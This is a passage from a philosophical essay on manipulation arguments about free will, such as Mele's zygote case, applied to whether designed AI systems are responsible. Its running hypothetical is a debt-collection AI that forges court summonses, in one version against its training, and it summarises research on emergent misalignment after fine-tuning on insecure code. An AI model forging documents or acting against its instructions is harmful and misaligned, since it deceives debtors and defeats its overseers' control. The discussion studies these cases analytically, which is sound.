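Pereboom argues against the distinction between the first two cases. Brief outside influences affect our decisions all the time. People behave worse after hearing that their team has lost, and a disgusting smell can make them judge others more harshly, but we don't say that their reasoning has stopped being their own. Pereboom sees no reason to treat the neuroscientists' button differently. To make the comparison closer, he imagines that egoism comes in units and that the scientists induce exactly fifteen, the minimum that will lead Plum to kill. If Plum had just had a pay rise, it would have taken sixteen, so the urge isn't irresistible and Plum is still responding to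 reasons.

This is a good objection to Fischer, but the more the button resembles a bad smell, the less obvious it is that Plum should escape blame. Pereboom anticipates this doubt and answers that the scientists correctly calculated that fifteen units would guarantee the murder. That does make the case sinister again, but the calculation is a fact about the scientists, and nothing corresponds to it in case 4, where Plum is supposed to be equally blameless.

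Some soft-liners argue that the relevant difference is the manipulator. Gideon Yaffe imagines a boy whom someone keeps in a dark room to make him docile, and another boy confined in the same way by bad luck. If the unlucky boy begins to develop differently, nothing pushes him back, whereas the captor will correct any departure from the plan. Manipulation therefore leaves its victim with fewer possible lives. This argument doesn't obviously cover Ernie, whom Diana never monitors. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) points out that Ernie would seem no freer if Diana died as soon as she had made the zygote.

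Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, has a version that does cover Ernie. To get what she wanted, Diana had to match the zygote to thirty years of circumstances, so that every childhood influence would push Ernie in the direction she had planned. The nature and surroundings of an ordinary causally determined person don't fit anyone's plan in this way. Schlosser grants that it usually makes no difference if someone arranges the occasion for an act. For example, a man who breaks a promise is just as responsible if Diana set up the temptation. But Schlosser thinks it does matter if she arranged *everything* that formed the man's character.

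Natalie starts out as kind as Sally did, but an electromagnetic storm over her house gives her a killer's values. Because nobody manipulated her, views like these imply that she is to blame and Sally isn't, which seems odd. Theories about history can explain why both women are excused, because something bypassed their ability to assess and revise their own values. But these theories can't explain why Ernie would be excused, since his abilities developed normally. Failing to excuse Ernie seems the less serious problem, because our reaction to Sally and Natalie is fairly firm, while many people aren't sure what to think about Ernie.

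### Kearns's dilemma

Manipulation can seem to remove responsibility even where determinism is false. Mele's character Paru undergoes the same treatment as Sally, but in a world with some real chance in it. Until the last moment, she might kill one neighbour, kill his twin or faint. She kills the first neighbour. She seems no more responsible than Sally, even though nothing determined her choice. Libertarians therefore have to explain cases like this too, and our unease begins to look like a response to the manipulation rather than to determinism.

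Stephen Kearns turns this suspicion into a dilemma for the zygote argument. If Diana's manipulation helps make Ernie unfree, he differs in an important way from people whom nobody manipulated, and the second premise is false. If it doesn't, Ernie should still seem intuitively unfree when we remove the manipulation or let it fail.

Kearns considers several cases in which the manipulator's plan fails, all in deterministic worlds. In one, Diana makes a mistake with the zygote, and Ernie lives a very different life from the one she planned. In another, her mistake leads him to discover the plan, and he rebels and lives an entirely different life. Both Ernies' actions are as determined as the original Ernie's, but only a committed incompatibilist would feel sure that they weren't free, and many people would say that the rebel obviously was.

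An incompatibilist might answer that manipulation and determinism each make Ernie unfree on their own. Kearns replies that we would then need a case of manipulation without determinism, and he supplies one in which Ernie might be incapacitated at any moment but otherwise does what Diana planned. Even if that Ernie is unfree, we learn little from his case about ordinary determined people. Mele compared Ernie with them because the past and the laws of nature fixed both their lives, but they don't fix the life of Kearns's Ernie.

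Kearns says this reply is neither hard-line nor soft-line, because it doesn't require a compatibilist to decide whether Ernie is responsible. If Ernie is responsible, incompatibilism is false, and if he isn't, we still have no independent reason to conclude the same about everybody else.

Todd reasonably answers that Diana can help us *see* that Ernie is unfree without making him unfree, just as a magnifying glass can reveal a crack in a cup without causing it. Schlosser objects that Todd is asking us to trust an intuition while denying that the feature which produced it is relevant. The objection isn't decisive, because the magnifying glass is also irrelevant to whether the cup is cracked. But before concluding that Ernie is unfree, we would want to know that Diana's role isn't distorting our judgment, and Kearns's cases of failed manipulation are the obvious check. When Diana's plan fails,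 the sense that Ernie is unfree mostly disappears, although determinism remains. An incompatibilist can say that our ordinary habits of blame have taken over again, but that explanation will appeal mainly to people who already think those habits are mistaken.

### Whether Diana could blame Ernie

Diana's guilt doesn't show that Ernie is innocent, even if being angry with her makes it tempting to think so. One person's blame doesn't have to reduce another's. In the Cat King case, the attacker and the two people who had deceived him were all guilty.

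Diana's responsibility may still distort our judgement of Ernie, and philosophers can test for this by changing her. Mele suggests making her "stark raving mad", so that she isn't responsible for anything. If Ernie still seems blameless, the reason can't be that we have shifted the blame to her. Natalie's storm is a cleaner test because there is nobody else to blame, but it applies only to people whose values change in adulthood, not to people like Ernie.

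Todd (2012), in *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, asks instead whether the manipulator could justifiably blame the person she manipulated. Suppose Ernie murders a man, exactly as his designer intended. It would be outrageous for the designer to condemn Ernie for it. Compatibilists who hold Ernie responsible will say that the designer lacks *standing*, the moral position to blame someone who may well deserve it. A habitual liar, for example, lacks standing to complain about other people's lies.

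Todd thinks this explanation fails. To avoid distractions, he replaces Diana with an all-knowing and perfectly good God who creates a deterministic world in which Ernie will kill Jones. Todd considers the usual reasons someone might lose standing to blame, such as hypocrisy or complicity, and argues that none of them properly applies to God. He says the best remaining explanation is that there is nothing to blame Ernie for, so incompatibilism is true.

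Matt King's reply is the most damaging. If Ernie is blameless, *nobody* can rightly blame him, including a stranger who reads about the murder. But the designer's blame seems objectionable in a way that the stranger's doesn't, and Todd's explanation doesn't account for that difference. McKenna (2018), in *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument*, plausibly explains it by arguing that the designer lacks standing because she intended the wrong she now complains of. Jones's family did not intend it, so on McKenna's explanation they can still blame Ernie if he deserves it.

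## Whether being designed excuses an AI system

Philosophers imagined a goddess, Diana, who plans the character of a person, Ernie, before he exists. Engineers routinely plan the character of AI systems. If Diana's planning excuses Ernie, then being designed would seem to excuse an AI system too, however capable it became.

### Motives a robot cannot shed

People who deny that robots can be responsible usually name a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness, emotion or a grasp of moral reasons. As Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), point out, engineers have an easy answer: they can promise to build the missing capacity into the next robot. So the two philosophers grant the robot all of these capacities. Their imagined robot is conscious, has feelings, reflects critically on its values and understands what its actions will do. They argue that it would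 still not be responsible, because it matters how it came to be this way. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers gave the robot its basic motives before it had any control over its own mind.
2. The robot cannot get rid of those motives.
3. A motive that an agent cannot get rid of is compelled, unless the agent arranged the compulsion.
4. A compelled motive is not authentically the agent's own.
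5. An agent is not responsible for actions rooted in motives that are not its own.
6. So the robot is not responsible for what it does out of its basic motives.

Steps 3 and 4 come from Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Mele calls an attitude practically unsheddable if the agent's own psychology stops her from voluntarily creating conditions in which she could drop or greatly weaken it. The exception in step 3 would cover a smoker who pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for cigarettes, because she chose to have the disgust even though she can't shed it.

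Mele's best-known victims of manipulation, Beth and Sally, lost values they already had. A new robot, like Ernie, has no earlier values, so Hakli and Mäkelä rely on a less famous passage in which Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable attitudes. The devil doesn't bypass the agent's control, because the agent had none yet, but Mele still counts the attitudes as compelled. Mele is undecided about whether Ernie is responsible, so Hakli and Mäkelä draw a firmer conclusion from his account than he does.

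Robots also learn, sometimes in ways that surprise their makers. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that a robot needs an objective before it can learn anything, because without one it would have no motive to do anything. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high score, and somebody has to decide how actions are scored. They therefore count the scoring rule, or reward function, as one of the robot's own motives. This motive guides everything the robot learns later, so the motives it learns are no more authentic than the one it started with.

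They contrast the robot with a mercenary whose tyrannical father brought him up to be a soldier. After a couple of years of killing people for a living, the mercenary starts to feel uncomfortable, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly all his old values and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could even imagine the same story about a robot.

Hakli and Mäkelä concluded in 2016 that robots cannot be morally responsible, although they said their aim was to find support for a common intuition, not to settle the question. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they defended the same conclusion as a conceptual point about all robots. They also rejected the suggestion that a person and a robot might form a "hybrid" agent in which the robot bears part of the responsibility. If they are right, the debt-collection system could bear none of the blame for the forged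 summonses, however much it understood.

### Design as covert control

The case against machine responsibility can also start from control. The philosopher Robert Kane used the term "covert nonconstraining control" for manipulation that leaves people doing exactly what they want, because the manipulator has arranged what they want. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and secretly blocks every option that would let Y spare Z. If Y wanted to hurt Z anyway and chooses to steal Z's savings, Y can still be to blame. But if X instead tampers with Y's mind so that Y can only form intentions to hurt Z, Y is much harder to blame.

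A machine's design seems both to limit its options and to determine how it chooses among them. On this view, the design has to do both, because people build machines for a purpose and want assurance that the machines will serve it. Letting a machine rewrite its own program doesn't free it from its design, because it would judge each change by standards that came from the original design. Adding randomness doesn't free it either, because the designer chose to add it and a random choice isn't an intended one.

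This reasoning could also excuse companies, because they too have founders, purposes and rules written in advance. Its defenders can reply that a company consists partly of people, whose values don't all come from its founders. Its directors may come to care about pollution, for example, and rewrite its policies. A machine's users and developers, by contrast, aren't part of it. On this view, design excuses an agent only if it controls the agent completely, which a company's design never does.

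Hakli and Mäkelä are inclined to draw the opposite conclusion from the role of the same human members. Because the members supply the group's purpose and control how it acts, it would be unfair to blame the group in its own right. This conclusion seems more natural, since if a company escapes its design only through its directors' free choices, that looks like a reason to blame the directors. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a machine, which has no directors inside it.

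If being designed excuses an AI system only when its designers control it completely, a system with a sufficiently weak design might still be responsible for what it does. For example, a robot's makers could tell it to make people happy by being happy itself, give it a general definition of happiness, and leave it to learn the rest from the happy people it meets. They would have steered it in a broad direction, much as parents and teachers steer a child. It is hard to say where a weak design ends and a strong one begins, or even what to measure to find out.

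A more serious problem is that weak design does not give a system control over itself. A shopping trolley with a bad wheel goes where nobody wants it to go, but that does not make it free. In version D of the summons case, the system forged documents against its training and instructions, which shows only that the developer lacked control over it. Weak design would at most remove one excuse, and to be responsible, the system would still need to be able to recognise the reasons against forgery and act on them.

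### The same objection applied to people

Nobody chooses their first motives. Babies want food and warmth before they can reflect on anything, and genes and upbringing shape much of what comes later. If unchosen motives excuse robots, it seems they should excuse everyone.

Hakli and Mäkelä expect this objection. They reply that being determined by outside factors doesn't by itself excuse anyone, and that the kind of determination matters. In their view, humans can acquire their characters authentically, whereas engineering a character is closer to manipulation.

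In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that their reply, as they restated it in 2019, addresses the wrong opponent. It would work against someone who thinks determinism excuses everybody, but Frankfurt and Fischer both think that people can be responsible in a deterministic world, and that a designed agent can be too. Frankfurt thinks history is irrelevant, and Fischer thinks a designed agent can have the right sort of history. To answer them, one has to explain why being engineered undermines responsibility when an ordinary childhood doesn't.

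Being unable to get rid of a motive doesn't seem to be enough to excuse acting on it. A father who forges a document to get his daughter into a better school may be acting out of a love he couldn't give up if he tried, but we still blame him, because he could have helped her in some other way. Similarly, a robot that couldn't stop wanting to collect debts might still be able to choose lawful ways of collecting them. A motive the robot can't get rid of is a much better excuse when it is specific, such as an irresistible desire to forge court papers.

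Hakli and Mäkelä also can't easily say that the difference is the engineer, because they accept Mele's view that the source of a compelled motive doesn't have to be an agent. That view fits the common reaction to Natalie, whose values changed in an electromagnetic storm. But if a storm can compel someone's motives, it is hard to see why evolution can't, and evolution gave all of us hunger and fear. They could instead say that only another agent's interference excuses. Gudmunsen says roughly this, with a condition about whose actions best explain the designed agent's behaviour. Natalie would then be to blame for what she did after the storm, which many people will find hard to accept.

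### A bad character from any source

Another reply accepts that someone else gave the machine its character but denies that this matters for one kind of blame. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) compare two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. He finds a man lying in a narrow lane and runs him over, because stopping would take time and nobody will find out. Tesber, a self-driving taxi, has the same goal, reasons the same way and does the same. Travis is plainly ruthless, and they argue that Tesber is too.

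One kind of blame depends on *attributability*, which means that someone's conduct shows a bad trait we can fairly attribute to her and disapprove of. Travis might have become ruthless because of a terrible childhood or because neuroscientists manipulated him. Either might make it unfair to punish him, but neither would make him any less ruthless. In the same way, it doesn't matter for this kind of blame that engineers gave the AI system Tesber its desires.

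This reply is good but limited, because Altehenger and colleagues don't claim that Tesber deserves punishment. If Hakli and Mäkelä are talking about what a robot deserves, as most philosophers who use manipulation cases are, the two sides don't disagree. Criminal conviction requires more than a fitting description of someone's character. English law, for example, won't convict a nine-year-old even if he is cruel.

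Their account has the odd consequence that whether an AI system is blameworthy can depend on how easily its designers could have made it better. They hold that an agent is blameworthy if its conduct is explained by the lack of a good desire, such as the desire not to kill. A lack of something explains an event only if the missing thing could easily have been there. Drought explains a failed harvest because it might well have rained. We don't say that the harvest failed because aliens didn't bring eternal life to Earth, even if that would have saved it. Tesber's lack of concern for human life explains what it did, because its designers could easily have given it that concern. A dog or a toddler couldn't easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so the lack of it explains much less of what they do.

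So Hakli and Mäkelä's reason for excusing the machine, that engineers can easily choose its desires, becomes part of the case for blaming it. That may be right if we only want to explain the killing. But if the designers could easily have given Tesber a better desire and didn't, our first complaint should surely be about them.

### What each theory asks of a designer

Gudmunsen's *Designing responsible agents* (2025) works out what each of the philosophers' replies to cases like Ernie's would mean for machines. It argues that every mainstream theory of responsibility allows a designed agent to be responsible. The theories put different constraints on the designer, and some would be much harder to meet than others.

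Frankfurt's view puts no constraint on the machine's past. The designer would have to build something with the right structure of desires, including desires about which desires to act on. Other theories that ignore history would require the machine to respond to reasons, perhaps including moral ones. Either may be very hard to build, but a machine switched on a minute ago might qualify, and we could in principle find out whether it did by studying the machine itself.

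Fischer's theory requires more, because the machine would have to make its way of deciding its own, as people do while growing up. On a natural reading, a developer couldn't meet this condition by training a model to say that it takes responsibility for its mistakes. The system would need a history in which it learned how its choices affected people. A debt-collection system that retains nothing about each debtor after finishing a letter would have great difficulty acquiring such a history.

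People who think that Diana's planning excuses Ernie have to set a stricter condition for responsibility. In the 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen accepts that design usually excuses and says that present machine-learning systems fail this condition. A designer's intention to make a self-governing agent wouldn't be enough to meet it, because the designer would still have to choose the agent's senses, abilities and limits, and those choices would keep shaping what it did. Gudmunsen compares such a designer to Daedalus giving Icarus wings made of wax.

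These constraints matter more to the summons case than the mere possibility of a responsible machine. If any of the theories is correct, an engineered system could be responsible. But a developer would still have to show that the particular system met the conditions, and pointing to how much it did unaided would not show that.

### How language models get their motives

Hakli and Mäkelä were thinking of robots whose objective somebody wrote down. Developers make language models less directly. In pretraining, a computer program adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's answers and training makes the behaviour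 behind high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers choose the objective at each stage without input from the model, which supports the first step of the argument. But it is less clear that the objective is one of the model's motives. A reward is normally a number that a training program uses to adjust the model. After training, the model can keep working without anyone calculating rewards.

A breeder who keeps the friendliest puppies from each litter will end up with friendly dogs, but not with dogs that want to meet the breeder's standard. Similarly, a language model's motives, if it has any, are whatever dispositions the scoring happened to strengthen, which may differ from what the developer was trying to reward. Someone could still argue that the model is excused because training gave it these dispositions before it could object. That argument is reasonable, but it no longer relies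 on the developer having decided what the model would want.

Whether such a model has desires depends partly on what a desire is. Altehenger and colleagues discuss a theory that you want something if your learning system responds to it with a reward signal. A model that has stopped learning might then have no desires. On a simpler theory, you want something if you are disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about, so the system in version C could want to collect 30 per cent of overdue accounts by the end of the quarter.

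But the system got that goal from the manager's instructions and could have a different one tomorrow. The motive that stays with it across tasks is more like a tendency to do what users ask. The system may well be unable to shed this tendency, but the tendency is broad, like the father's love for his daughter, and doesn't by itself explain why the system chose forgery over a polite reminder.

Pretraining looks like a fairly weak form of design in one respect, because the objective of predicting text includes no instruction about how to treat debtors. The model learns about honesty and fraud from a huge number of authors whose values the developer didn't choose. This is a little like a company's directors bringing their own values to work, except that directors can think again when a new case comes up, while the authors take no part in the model's decisions. Later training is a stronger form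 of design, because the developer is aiming for particular behaviour, such as refusing to forge documents.

The claim that a model can't shed its motives is mostly true of current systems. A model may criticise one of its own tendencies in writing and then show the same tendency in the next conversation, because writing the criticism doesn't normally change the model. But this seems to be a result of how developers run these systems rather than an inherent limit of machines. A developer could let a system choose some of its own further training. If the system used this to become more honest, it would have done something rather like what the mercenary did.

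One could object that the system would be judging its old values by standards that earlier training had given it, but the mercenary is in much the same position. He changed because killing began to make him uncomfortable, and he hadn't chosen to be someone who could feel that discomfort. If he can become responsible by criticising some of his unchosen motives on the basis of others, it isn't obvious why a machine never could.

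### Misbehaviour that nobody installed

A developer may also train a model to do one thing and find that it has learned to do others. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to answer general questions in toxic and otherwise problematic ways, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available coding model. It didn't appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

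Suppose, similarly, that the developer of the debt-collection system fine-tunes it on a batch of old letters that exaggerate what debtors owe, and the system starts forging summonses. The developer has helped to cause the forgery, and may have been careless, but didn't choose it. Diana, by contrast, worked out what Ernie would do and made him so that he would do it. It would be strange to say that this developer had designed the system to forge summonses. The case is also awkward for the view that design controls a machine because its makers need assurance about what it will do, since this developer wanted that assurance and didn't get it.

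Perhaps intention isn't important. Gudmunsen imagines that Diana can create Ernie only by doing something that will also change the values of his mother, Mary. Diana foresees the change but doesn't aim at it, and she still seems to have manipulated Mary. But Diana knew what would happen, and nobody in the fine-tuning case did. To excuse the system there, we would have to say that even accidental, unforeseen influence is enough.

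That view is possible, but it excuses the system because something outside its control gave it a bad disposition before it could do anything about it, which is no longer really an argument about design. Natalie's storm did the same to her, which helps the argument, but unlucky genes or a neglectful home can do something similar to a child. Anyone who thinks such children can become responsible adults needs to explain what the children gain as they grow up that the system lacks. The obvious candidates are abilities, such as responding to moral reasons and revising one's values, but Hakli and Mäkelä's argument assumes from the start that the robot has all of those.

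Training on insecure code had different effects depending on how the researchers presented the code, as the educational examples show. The effects probably also depended on what the model had already learned about why people write such code. If so, the disposition came partly from the fine-tuning and partly from earlier training on human text, and no single person installed it. This makes the system a bit more like a person whose character has many sources, although it doesn't show that the system understood good or bad intentions.

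Later work gives reason for caution in treating emergent misalignment as a change of character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment produced through narrow training was very sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, further training could again push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. They also found only limited evidence of a stable change inside the models.

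The misbehaviour isn't a single trait, either. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 sets of training data, and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. They also warn that the usual tests can mistake a loss of ability for misalignment. It would be a mistake to call a system dishonest if it sent a false summons because fine-tuning had made it worse at telling documents apart.

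These results make it harder to call a model ruthless or dishonest based on one act. When we call Travis ruthless, we assume that he would act similarly in many other situations. To say the same of the debt-collection system, someone would have to test it in a range of situations, because they couldn't tell from a misalignment score on a standard set of questions which bad traits it had, or whether it had any that lasted.

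They are weaker evidence against the claim that the system can't shed its motives. A disposition can be fragile and still unsheddable in Mele's sense, because his definition concerns what the agent can voluntarily do about it. Once someone reports the forged letters, the developer may be able to remove the system's tendency to forge with a little more training. The system usually can't arrange that training, even if it can explain well why forging a summons is wrong.

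## Finding the causal source of an action

Suppose a developer trains a system, a manager gives it a task, and the system forges a court summons. The training, the task and the system's own decision all helped cause the forgery. In 2017 Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a way to decide which of an action's causes is its source, and argued that people are responsible only for actions whose source lies in them. They wanted to explain why an ordinary man in a deterministic world is responsible for what he does, while a man whose life was planned by a goddess could be innocent. Their test also suits AI systems, because investigators can change a system's instructions or training and see how its actions change.

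### Danny and Manny

In *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* (2020), Tierney and Glick describe the two cases that Deery and Nahmias compare. Danny's parents conceive him in the usual way in a deterministic world. Thirty years later he finds a wallet containing $500 and its owner's ID, thinks about returning it, and decides to keep the money. Manny lives the same life, except that the goddess Diana assembled his zygote because she wanted him to steal that money. Deery and Nahmias think that Danny can be responsible for the theft and that Manny can't.

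One way to find the causal source of an action starts from interventionism, the theory that, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces this to the commonsense idea that causes are things we can use to control their effects. An intervention changes one factor from outside while leaving everything else as it was. This is better than looking for patterns in records. Firms that set high collection targets might also tend to buy badly trained systems, so high targets and forgery would go together even if the targets did not cause the forgery. Finding out whether the target matters requires changing the target and keeping the same system.

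By this standard Manny's decision and Diana's plan are both causes of the theft. Deery and Nahmias choose between causes by comparing how strongly each one is related to the action. Let Y be the action, X and W two of its causes, and C the background conditions. R1 is the relation between X and Y, and R2 is the relation between W and Y. R1 is stronger than R2 if and only if:

1. with C held fixed, R1 predicts the value of Y for a wider range of interventions on X than R2 does for interventions on W; and
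2. R1 still predicts the value of Y across a wider range of relevant changes to C than R2 does.

The causal source is the factor with the strongest relation to the action, and two factors can tie. Tierney and Glick distinguish two conditions, reliability and stability. *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* explains that stability comes in degrees, because a cause may keep producing its effect through many changes in the background or only a few.

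Danny would still have kept the money if it had been raining, but not if a police officer had appeared. The officer would have stopped Manny too. But Diana would have foreseen the officer and made a different zygote, so her plan leads to the theft in more circumstances than Manny's decision does. That makes her the source of what Manny did. Nobody planned Danny's life, so his own decision is the source of his theft.

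The psychologist Marius Usher objects that Diana finished her work thirty years before the theft and couldn't have done anything about rain on the day. Tierney and Glick answer that we should compare whole histories. If it had been going to rain, Diana would have planned for rain from the start.

This gives Diana an extraordinary power of prediction. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that determinism doesn't make perfect prediction possible in any world with laws of nature like ours. AI developers certainly don't have this power.

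### Changing the instruction and the reward

Suppose investigators run the debt-collection system thousands of times and count how often it forges a summons. First they change the manager's instruction. Then they restore the original instruction and retrain the system with a different reward. The figures below are invented.

| Version | What the investigators change | Lowest chance of forgery | Highest chance of forgery | Difference |
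|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the manager orders the forgery | Instruction | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| A: the manager orders the forgery | Reward | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C: the manager sets a lawful target | Instruction | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| C: the manager sets a lawful target | Reward | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

In version A, the investigators compare the order to forge with an order to send an ordinary reminder. In version C, they compare the manager's target of 30 per cent of overdue accounts with a target of 20 per cent. In both versions, they try two rewards, one that penalises dishonest letters heavily and one that counts only the money collected. The developer's actual reward was between these two, and with the 30 per cent target it gave a 0.32 chance of forgery. In this example, a reward for honesty stops the system from forging unprompted but does little to make it refuse an order to forge.

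The instruction makes nearly all the difference in version A, as the reward does in version C. So among the people involved, the source has moved from the collection firm, whose manager gives the instructions, to the developer. It hasn't moved to the machine, because the system's decision matters just as much when it obeys an order as when it thinks of the forgery itself. If the investigators could force that decision, the chance of forgery in both versions would be about 1 if the system decided to forge and about 0 if it decided not to. The decision therefore can't explain what changed between the versions.

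These differences are only a rough substitute for Deery and Nahmias's first condition, which concerns the range of interventions, not the size of their effects. They also don't test the second condition. To do that, the investigators would have to repeat the runs with other debtors, wording and managers, and see whether the reward still made a large difference.

The result also depends heavily on which alternatives the investigators choose. The instruction looks unimportant in version C partly because they compared one target with another. If the manager had instead told the system to send a fixed reminder letter, the chance of forgery would have fallen from 0.32 to about 0.02, as it was with the reminder in version A. A safer reward would have reduced it by the same amount, so the manager and the developer tie on that comparison. Similarly, the reward would matter much more in version A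 if the investigators tried one that trained the system to refuse criminal orders.

So an expert witness could make either company look like the source by choosing a convenient comparison. A court would first have to decide which alternatives each company could reasonably have chosen, and the test can't settle that.

### The nearest cause

The system's decision is always the last step before the forgery, so it will usually predict the forgery better than anything earlier. If that were enough to make the system the source, it would be the source in every version, and Manny would be the source of his theft.

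Deery and Nahmias's second condition avoids this result for Manny. It also works in version A, because a manager who tries other wording or another model after a refusal may still get his forgery, just as Diana's plan would have succeeded despite the police officer.

Nobody in version C resembles Diana. The developer chose a bad reward, but it wouldn't have adjusted the training to make sure the forgery still happened if circumstances changed, and it would probably have tried to prevent the forgery. Deery and Nahmias accept that Manny can be responsible for the theft if Diana's plan isn't its strongest cause. By the same reasoning, their test, applied strictly, could make the system the source of the forgery in version C, and even more plausibly in version D, where the developer trained it not to forge.

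Finding the causal source of an action matters less than it seems to, because being the source isn't enough for responsibility. A robot vacuum cleaner that knocks over a vase may be the source of the breakage, but nobody thinks it deserves blame. Deery and Nahmias start with people who already have the abilities that compatibilists require, such as reasons-responsiveness, and ask whether something outside them is the real source of what they do. Their test can show that such a person has an excuse, but it can't show that a machine has the abilities it would need to be responsible at all.

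Gudmunsen's view that design usually excuses the designed agent rests on the same account of causation. Gudmunsen argues that designers are normally the source of what their creations do, because designers adapt their methods to the circumstances to get the result they want. For example, someone designing a golf ball for the Moon would use a heavier material to make up for the weaker gravity. This argument is convincing for behaviour the designer wants, but no developer would adapt its methods to preserve a tendency to forge court papers. Designers therefore seem to have a weaker claim to be the source of a system's unwanted behaviour than of its intended behaviour.

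### The boss, the assassin and the pothole

The two conditions can also point to different people. In Tierney and Glick's main example, a mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy, and she decides to poison the enemy's dinner on a Thursday. Her decision is the more reliable cause, because she chooses the method, the day and the time, while the boss chooses only whether to hire a killer and which one. But the boss's decision is the more stable cause. Because he is paying her, she goes ahead even if it rains or she catches a cold, and if she fails, he can hire someone else.

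Neither decision satisfies both conditions, so on a strict reading neither is the source and neither person is responsible. That can't be right. Tierney and Glick consider several repairs:

- If either condition is enough, the boss and the assassin are both sources. But Manny's decision is as reliable a cause of the theft as Diana's, so he becomes a source too, and the difference between him and Danny disappears.
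- If only reliability counts, the boss escapes responsibility.
- If only stability counts, the assassin escapes.
- If being a source comes in degrees, the boss and the assassin can both be responsible. But Manny's decision is related to his theft exactly as strongly as Danny's is to his, so they are equally responsible.

Relying on stability has another awkward result. A distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes, and the crash would not have happened if either the distraction or the pothole had been absent. If the pothole would cause crashes in a wider range of conditions than the distraction would, the pothole is the source and the driver isn't responsible. The source could even be a careful truck driver whose vehicle made the crash worse. Saying that the pothole only reduces the distracted driver's responsibility doesn't help much, since careless drivers usually crash into something.

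Deery and Nahmias could reply that the pothole explains the crash but not why the driver was distracted. They could then excuse him only if something outside him was the source of his own conduct. This seems a good answer to the pothole case, but it doesn't help with the assassin, because the boss's money explains why she decided to kill.

The assassin is therefore the more serious problem. She resembles the East German border guards, who could be guilty even though their leaders were perpetrators too, since a powerful cause behind someone's action doesn't by itself excuse that person.

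Tierney and Glick think Deery and Nahmias have found a good guide to where to intervene, but not to whom to blame. Filling the pothole may be the best way to prevent more crashes, even though the driver was at fault. Similarly, the figures for version C are good evidence that changing the reward would prevent forgeries, but weaker evidence that the developer deserves blame for them.

### Whether anyone has to intend the act

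In 2014, Robyn Repko Waller proposed a narrower condition, which Gudmunsen quotes. Under this condition, a person deserves less blame for an act than she otherwise would if another agent intends her to do it and succeeds in bringing it about by intervening, provided she didn't deliberately get the agent to have that intention.

The second requirement excludes people who merely let something happen. Suppose an office worker notices an open safe and leaves it open, hoping that a colleague will steal the cash. The worker's hope doesn't make the colleague any less to blame. The third requirement deals with a man who wants to start a fight, expects to lose his nerve and brings a friend to goad him. He can't use the friend's encouragement as an excuse.

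Gudmunsen keeps the requirement of another agent but drops the requirement of intention. Under the resulting rule, Agentless Sources, you aren't autonomous in doing something, and can't be responsible for it, if another agent's action is its causal source. A manipulator who changes someone's values as a side effect of another plan can therefore excuse that person, but a pothole can't excuse anyone because it isn't an agent.

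Gudmunsen relies partly on Fischer's *Zygote Argument Remixed*, which also treats a creator's distant intentions as irrelevant, though Fischer takes that as a reason to hold Ernie responsible.

The two rules agree about version A, assuming the system can deserve blame. Waller would reduce the system's blame because the manager intended the forgery and brought it about. Gudmunsen would remove the blame completely if the manager's instruction was the source of the forgery. In version C, nobody intended a forgery, so Waller's condition gives the system no excuse, but Gudmunsen's rule still excuses it if the developer's choice of reward was the source.

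Gudmunsen's rule might excuse almost everyone, since parents, teachers and friends influence so much of what we do. Gudmunsen replies that they are rarely the *source* of it. Choosing to have a child doesn't fix the child's genes the way Diana fixed Ernie's. An upbringing may account for particular habits but not for most of a person's actions, although a cult's influence might. People also have desires that came from evolution rather than from another agent, such as a taste for sugar and salt. Gudmunsen thinks that these desires protect our autonomy, because a manipulator has to overcome them as well as our reasoning, and that almost all artificial systems lack this protection.

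The causal source of an action is less clear for language models, because they learn from many people's writing and none of those people is likely to be the source of what a model does.

Waller's condition seems closer to how we usually treat people. If a teacher's careless remark leaves a pupil with a lifelong contempt for the poor, it would be odd to say that the pupil can never be blamed for acting on it, even if the remark explains his conduct better than anything else does. But if the teacher had spent years instilling that contempt to make him cruel, the pupil would seem to have a better excuse. Waller's condition also has the more modest effect, since it reduces blame without necessarily removing it.

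### Experiments on manipulated people

Psychologists have tested whether other people's intentions affect ordinary judgements of blame. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), gave 78 American adults one of two stories about a government that destroys farm machinery and food stores. Hungry workers then hear that a nearby village has food, raid it and kill innocent people. In one story the government causes the shortage so that the workers will attack, and in the other it does so by accident. The workers know nothing about any plan and face the same situation in both.

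Participants who read about the plan blamed the workers less and the government more. Average agreement that the workers deserved blame was 4.35 with the plan and 5.32 without it, where higher numbers mean more agreement. For the government, the averages were 6.27 with the plan and 5.05 without it.

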